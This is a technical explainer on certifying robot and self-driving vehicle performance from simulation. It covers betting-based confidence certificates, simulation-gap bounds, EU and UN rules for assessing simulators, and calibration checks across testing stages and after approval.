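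1. Collect a bank of simulators and record the mean and variance of the scores in each. Give them all equal weight.
2. List candidate values for the real average, such as every percentage from 0 to 100. Give each candidate a wealth of 1.
3. Before each real trial, calculate the weighted average m of the simulators' means and v of their variances. The stake against candidate c is κ × (m − c) / (v + (m − c)²). The number κ, at most 1, sets how bold the bets are, and a cap on the stake keeps the wealth above zero.
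4. Run the real trial and multiply each candidate's wealth by 1 + stake × (y − c), where y is the real score.
5. Give more weight to simulators whose mean and variance fit the real score well.
6. Reject every candidate whose wealth has ever reached 20. The certificate runs from the lowest remaining candidate to the highest.

Suppose the simulators predict 90% success for the pavement robot, so m = 0.9 and v = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the candidate is 50%. With full stakes (κ = 1), the stake is 0.4 / (0.09 + 0.16) = 1.6. Each success multiplies the wealth by 1 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.8, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. Five successes in a row bring the wealth to 18.9, and a sixth brings it to 34, at which point the tester rejects 50%. With one failure, the tester needs eight successes to reject it.

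The threshold of 20 comes from the chosen error rate of 5%. If the robot's true success rate is 50%, a trial is equally likely to multiply the wealth by 1.8 or by 0.2, which average to 1. More generally, if a candidate is true, y − c averages zero, so no choice of stake can make its wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that its wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. There is therefore at least a 95% probability that the true value stays in the certificate throughout the test. A tester can look at the result after every trial and stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Stopping this way would invalidate an interval based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds only for a number of trials fixed in advance.

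### Why a bad simulator only widens the interval

Only real scores change the wealth. The simulators affect the size and direction of the stakes, and the 95% guarantee holds for any stakes chosen before the outcome is known. Bad predictions lead to bad bets, so the wealth for false candidates grows slowly or shrinks, and the tester fails to reject them. The table shows this for the 50% candidate, with full stakes and constant predictions.

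| Predicted success | Wealth multiplier after a success | After a failure | Successes in a row needed to reject 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 17 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | No number is enough |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 | No number is enough |

If the robot really succeeds 90% of the time, a tester using the last prediction would never exclude 50% from the interval. The interval would very probably contain 90%, but it would be too wide to be useful. Using a varied set of simulators reduces this risk, because the weights shift towards the more accurate ones. Chen and Weng prove that the penalty for adding simulators grows only with the logarithm of their number.

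SureSim's pairing method works best when the simulator's error is the same in every trial, even if that error is large, while betting works best when at least one simulator has the right mean and variance, even if it cannot predict any single trial.

The guarantee holds only if the real trials are independent draws from the conditions of use and the tester sets each stake before seeing the outcome. If the tester repeats failed deliveries until they succeed and records only the last attempt, the interval will be too optimistic regardless of which simulators are used.

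### How much narrower the certificates were

Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data and three physical robots. A Unitree G1 humanoid followed joystick commands, a four-legged robot withstood blows from a pendulum, and a wheeled robot with an arm located targets. The tests on the last two robots replayed recorded results. On average, the certificates were 51.6% narrower than those from nine other methods. The reduction was 10% with at most 10 real trials, 32.3% with at most 30 and 37.3% with at most 50.

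These averages leave out SureSim, which needs pairs and so could be applied only to the humanoid. They also leave out the classical t-test and z-test because neither guarantees coverage. The t-test sometimes gave a narrower interval, but in the artificial data its intervals contained the true value too rarely.

Reducing Hoeffding's plus or minus 25 points by 32.3% would give about plus or minus 17 points, which is roughly what the exact binomial interval gives for 21 successes in 30 trials. So for pass-or-fail trials, much of the improvement over Hoeffding's inequality is available without simulators. The betting method is more useful for graded scores, such as tracking errors, and for testers who want to stop early.

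It is also unclear how much simulating the robot contributed. Most of the "simulators" were probability distributions over scores (up to 756 in one bank), with no robot or physics in them. The replayed tests used only such distributions. For the humanoid, three versions of a physics simulation performed about the same overall as artificial banks that were much larger, although the physics versions narrowed the interval faster in the first few trials. The results therefore support the betting method more than the use of realistic simulators with it.

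### A separate limit for each state and action

All the methods so far measure the gap over whole runs. A limit on the gap that depends on what the robot is doing could be more useful to its controller. For example, the pavement robot's model might be accurate on a straight path but poor during hard braking, so the controller would need extra room only when braking hard.

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) learn such a limit. They compare a simple mathematical model of a robot with a detailed simulator that includes random effects. At each of many sampled states, they try every available action 1,000 times in the simulator and average the next state. They then fit a function that is at least as large as the difference between this average and the model's prediction, and add margins for chance error and for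 the states between the samples.

The margins depend on the assumptions that the random variation has a known limit and that a small change in the current state cannot cause a large change in the average next state. The researchers estimate both limits from data. If the true limits are larger than the estimates, the learned function may be too small and the controller may steer the robot too close to an obstacle. This is likely to happen during contact, because a robot that just touches a kerb moves very differently from one that just misses it.

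In a test with a small wheeled robot, an earlier controller that ignored the simulator's randomness led to 44 collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, compared with none when the learned limits were used. The paper gives a 95.95% guarantee that the average path reaches the target safely, but individual runs can still hit an obstacle that the average path avoids. The proof also limits the chance of error only at one state and action at a time, and a run passes through many.

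Both sides of this comparison are models, so it does not yet certify real performance. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work. Repeating every action 1,000 times at each sampled state would be impractical on a physical robot.

### Rare failures and new conditions

Apart from the limits for single states, these methods mainly certify an average over the conditions that engineers sampled. About 60 real trials without a failure show only that the real failure rate is below about 5%, and a million simulated runs without a failure cannot lower that figure unless engineers assume a limit on the gap between simulation and reality. Betting methods face the same restriction. When they test a success rate of c, the largest permitted stake multiplies the wealth by at most 1/c after each success, so 60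 successes can rule out only success rates up to 95.1%.

An average of pass/fail results also gives a harmless failure the same weight as a dangerous one. *Sim2Val* acknowledges that average performance may miss safety problems, and *X4Val* leaves the worst outcomes to future work. Vincent and colleagues provide limits for bad outcomes, such as the stopping distance that 95% of runs stay within. But with an assumed gap of 0.05, no number of simulated runs is enough to calculate that limit, and robust conformal prediction has the same problem.

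Another problem, as *Sim2Val* notes, is that test drives often overrepresent difficult or interesting scenes. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the scenes, as with the rainy frames, but not if a condition is missing from the real trials.

Simulating the missing condition does not solve this. Suppose the pavement robot succeeds in 80% of simulated deliveries on dry ground and 70% of those in snow, while its real success rates are 70% and 30%. Engineers who collect all their pairs in summer will find that the simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 points. If they apply that correction to the simulated deliveries in snow, they will estimate a success rate of 60%, twice the real one. Simulating more deliveries in snow will narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting the error.

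## What do regulators and developers require of simulated evidence?

The driving rules let manufacturers use simulated tests as evidence if they show that the simulator is accurate enough for its purpose. In the EU, they must also test the vehicle physically. The EU's procedure for assessing simulators does not include a check of whether the vehicle's own confidence scores are calibrated. The driving rules use the words "calibration" and "coverage" differently, to mean tuning a simulator's parameters to match measurements and the share of possible driving situations that the tests include, respectively.

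### Which rules apply, and since when

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a fixed route or in a car park. The current version dates from 24 March 2026. The latest amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added detailed rules for automated parking but left the assessment of simulators unchanged.

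In June 2026 a UN forum approved two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One of them, UN Regulation 185, belongs to a treaty under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

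The other text, Global Technical Regulation 26, has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country is expected to start adopting such a regulation into national law, in whole or in part, and must give notice if it decides it can't. The agency is also updating its own voluntary guidance, and its comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of UN vehicle documents.

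### How the EU assesses a simulator

The EU regulation sets out a credibility assessment for any simulator used as evidence. The steps below apply it to an invented manufacturer that simulates emergency braking for pedestrians.

1. Define the scope. The manufacturer describes what the simulator will test, its assumptions and its known limits, and justifies the remaining difference from reality. Here the scope is dry roads at up to 50 km/h.
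2. Check the software. The manufacturer looks for coding faults, estimates numerical errors and varies the inputs to find out which matter most. Here the most important one is the grip of the road.
3. Compare the simulator with reality. The manufacturer chooses measures, such as the detection rate, the car's speed or the moment when it starts to brake. It sets a threshold for agreement and shows that the simulator meets it.
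4. Analyse the uncertainty. The manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the input data, the parameters and the structure of the model, then calculates how all of it affects the results. It adds a safety margin where needed.
5. Submit to independent checks. The approval authority assesses the documents and may run physical tests of its own.

The manufacturer collects the evidence in a "simulation handbook" and keeps every version of the simulator that produced data for approval. The manufacturer may rely on the simulator only within the range of tests that the assessment defines.

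For the fourth step, suppose the coefficient of friction between tyre and road is 0.8 in the simulator but could be as low as 0.7 on a real dry road. From 50 km/h, a car braking as hard as the tyres allow stops in 12.3 metres at 0.8 and 14.0 metres at 0.7. A car that stops one metre short of the pedestrian in simulation could therefore hit the pedestrian on a real road. The manufacturer would have to require a gap of nearly two metres in simulation.

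This analysis covers the simulator's uncertainty, not the car's. Suppose the car's detector reports pedestrians with 0.95 confidence, and these reports are correct 95% of the time on rendered images but 80% of the time on real ones. In the third step, the manufacturer might notice a problem if it compared detection rates, but the procedure doesn't require it to compare confidence with accuracy.

The procedure also lets the manufacturer set its own threshold for agreement and choose whether to validate single parts, such as the sensor or braking model, or the whole system, depending on the simulator's purpose. Validating the parts separately can miss errors that arise between them, such as a delay between detection and braking. Research on driving simulators has the same weakness. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 reported measures from more than one of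 four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

Testing alone can't meet the requirement that the validation scenarios be sufficient for the simulator to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside them. Comparisons made in summer can't establish that the simulator will perform the same way in snow, as the pavement robot's deliveries showed. The safety margin is also less definite than a performance certificate, because the procedure sets no minimum probability that the real result lies within the margin.

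### Physical tests for approval

The EU regulation does not allow approval based on simulation alone. The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on public roads, as far as they are relevant to where the vehicle will drive. The lane-keeping test, for example, lasts at least five minutes. The collision-avoidance tests cover 14 kinds of scenario, including a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a fallen bicycle in the lane.

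These tests can reveal gross faults but not rare ones. Even if the 14 scenarios were a random sample of dangerous situations, a car that passed each one once could still fail in up to 19% of such situations (with 95% confidence). The scenarios are not a random sample, since the manufacturer knows the list in advance.

Another test checks that the car does not brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. A manufacturer therefore cannot pass both this test and the collision tests by making the car brake for everything. But a car can pass both kinds of test even if its detector's confidence is badly calibrated. If the detector gives every pedestrian in the tests a score of 0.99 and every branch 0.90, a braking threshold of 0.95 makes the car brake for every pedestrian and no branch, even though 0.90 is far too high a score for a branch.

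### What the UN rules add

The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

For simulators, the requirements resemble the EU's. A June 2026 proposal to amend the draft rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Under the earlier draft, according to Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, they must also estimate numerical errors and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum level of realism but calls for quality in proportion to the risk. London, who works for the driving simulator company rFpro, suggests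 that the drafters avoided a fixed threshold because a simulator's accuracy depends so much on how engineers configure it.

Regulation 185 also requires scenario coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. Manufacturers have to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they use to judge that their tests include enough of the vehicle's operating conditions. Assessors then consider the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests. None of the quoted paragraphs mentions prediction sets or a model's confidence. Foretellix sells software for measuring scenario coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading of the regulation.

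Scenario coverage can be high even when the sim-to-real gap is large. If the pavement robot's developers test snow only in simulation, snow still counts as covered, even though the simulator greatly overestimates the robot's success there. Assessors would discover the overestimate only if they also asked for evidence that the simulator is accurate in snow.

An explanation that the European Commission proposed in April 2026 would also allow the authority to run its own confirmatory tests virtually, if they stay within the simulator's scope. A second set of runs in the same simulator can reveal that a manufacturer chose easy scenarios, but it repeats any error in the simulator.

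The UN groups are still working on these questions and aim to adopt a guidance document in March 2027. The next phase of work includes the credibility of simulators. Japan has proposed looking separately at end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. Such a network may not produce a list of detected objects, so its developer would have to check the calibration of something else, such as its predicted path.

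Regulators are close to discussing calibration itself. In March 2026, China gave a UN group on artificial intelligence a paper on managing uncertainty from prediction to planning, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. A Dutch proposal from October 2026 would instead regulate AI through companies' internal processes, to avoid a new approval each time a model is updated. Each update can change a model's calibration, so those processes would have to include a new check on real data.

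### The EU AI Act and NIST's guidance

The EU AI Act has broader requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that state how accurate they are and what could reduce that accuracy. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Neither article mentions calibration or the coverage of prediction sets.

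A developer could still argue that Article 13 implicitly requires calibration, because an operator cannot correctly interpret "98% confident" if the model is right 58% of the time. Argüello Ron and colleagues read the articles similarly for their search-and-rescue models, but as a guide to what developers should disclose rather than as a legal finding.

The two articles do not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves vehicles under existing approval law, which includes the 2022 regulation, and requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. The articles may apply to other robots if their AI is a safety component of a regulated product or serves a use the Act lists as high-risk. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for safety components. In November 2025 the Commission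 proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Argüello Ron and colleagues describe recent guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, including NIST AI 800-3, as dealing with uncertainty in AI benchmark results. This uncertainty concerns how precisely a test has measured a system, which is different from whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers' terrain classifier was right on 58.1% of real patches, with a narrow 95% interval of 57.3% to 59.0% when they treated patches as independent, yet it was badly overconfident. A developer could therefore report a precise accuracy, with a proper interval, for a model whose confidence scores are unreliable.

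### How developers validate their simulators

Companies check their simulators at different levels and report their own figures. London reports that rFpro compared its simulated lighting, fog and cloud with theoretical data, and its camera model with both theoretical and experimental data. The article gives no error figures. rFpro also documents the conditions in which each part is valid and its known limitations. This is useful evidence about the images, but it does not show how a particular detector behaves on them. A small remaining difference in noise may leave one detector unaffected and raise another's confidence.

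In *Sim2Val*, NVIDIA researchers instead compared driving behaviour in paired simulated and real drives. The simulated and real distances to the nearest vehicle at intersections had a correlation above 0.9. Unlike rFpro's checks, this comparison includes the driving software and quantifies uncertainty, but only about the car's average performance. The researchers did not compare the software's confidence with its accuracy.

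Neither check could replace the other. Engineers who know only that the images are realistic have to assume that the software will respond to them normally. If they know only that distances agree at intersections, they have to assume that the agreement extends to other places and other measures, including collisions. Companies also lack a common scale for such results, though London mentions that an industry group, ASAM's Quantifying Simulation Quality, is trying to create one.

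### From the simulator to the road

Developers replace simulated parts with real ones in stages between pure simulation and open use. The EU regulation defines most of these stages. In software-in-the-loop testing, nearly final software runs on ordinary computers. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds the final hardware of one subsystem, and vehicle-in-the-loop testing puts a real vehicle in a partly virtual environment. In silent running, the software processes live sensor data while a person drives, but its commands have no effect.

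| Stage | Differences from reality that it can expose | Differences that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | Few, though it finds faults in the code | Sensors, computing hardware, physics, people |
| Hardware in the loop | Slow calculations, late or lost messages | Real images, tyres and brakes, people |
| Vehicle in the loop | Delays and errors in steering and braking | The look and behaviour of real traffic |
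| Closed course | Real sensors and physics acting together | Real people's behaviour, the variety of streets |
| Silent running | Real scenes, sensors and traffic | Effects of the software's own actions |

Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that these labels don't fully specify which parts are simulated. In one vehicle-in-the-loop test, for example, the real camera might film a screen, while in another the computer might skip the detector and feed a list of virtual vehicles straight to the planner.

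Hardware-in-the-loop testing is the first stage at which a developer can check whether the vehicle's computer is fast enough to estimate uncertainty. In *Mind the Gap!*, the small real car could perform only a quarter as many dropout runs per image as the simulator, a limit that a hardware test would reveal before the car moved. But if the test still uses rendered images, the confidence scores are simulated results, even though the computer is real.

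A closed course adds real images, but the pedestrians in them are often dummies on moving platforms. The EU regulation requires such targets to match the sensor characteristics of what they replace, but a detector may still be more or less confident about a dummy than about a real person. A dummy also moves as programmed, so the test can't show whether the car predicts human behaviour correctly.

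Silent running gives the best evidence of calibration on real inputs, because scenes, light and traffic occur at their real frequencies. The developer still needs correct labels, from human annotators or from later frames that show what an object was. Because a person is driving, however, silent running doesn't show what happens when the system's outputs control the car. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that tests on recorded data and tests in which the system acts can reveal failures on different inputs.

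The pavement robot shows how misleading this can be. Its vision model was always 90% confident, but it was right on 95% of frames in the middle of the pavement and 70% beside the kerb. If a careful person steers the robot during silent running and keeps it beside the kerb only 2% of the time, the model is right on 94.5% of frames and looks underconfident. When the robot steers itself, it spends half its time beside the kerb, so the same model is right on only 82.5% of frames and is overconfident.

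Combining the two stages can correct the errors of each. A closed-course test would show that the robot spends half its time beside the kerb, and silent running measures the model's accuracy in each position on real streets. Weighting those accuracies by the closed-course shares of time gives the right answer, 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 82.5%. This works only if the robot drifts to the kerb as often on the course as on the street, and if silent running includes enough frames from beside the kerb, which would make up about 20 of every 1,000.

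### Evidence after approval

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to keep comparing the evidence with reality after approval. They must report serious collisions without delay and certain other events within a month. Every year, they must show that the vehicle's safety on the road is consistent with the assessment made before it went on sale.

This comparison is weak for the rarest events. The EU's approval scheme limits registrations to 1,500 vehicles of one type per year for most uses. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 50,000 kilometres without a death, or 75 million kilometres in total, the 95% upper confidence bound on the death rate would still be four per 100 million kilometres.

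Regulators are therefore interested in near misses, which are much more common than crashes. A European Commission presentation from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of possible warning measures on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. AUROC only shows how well a measure ranks crashes as riskier than normal driving, so a manufacturer that wanted to use either measure as an alarm would still have to set a threshold and check it on its own vehicles.
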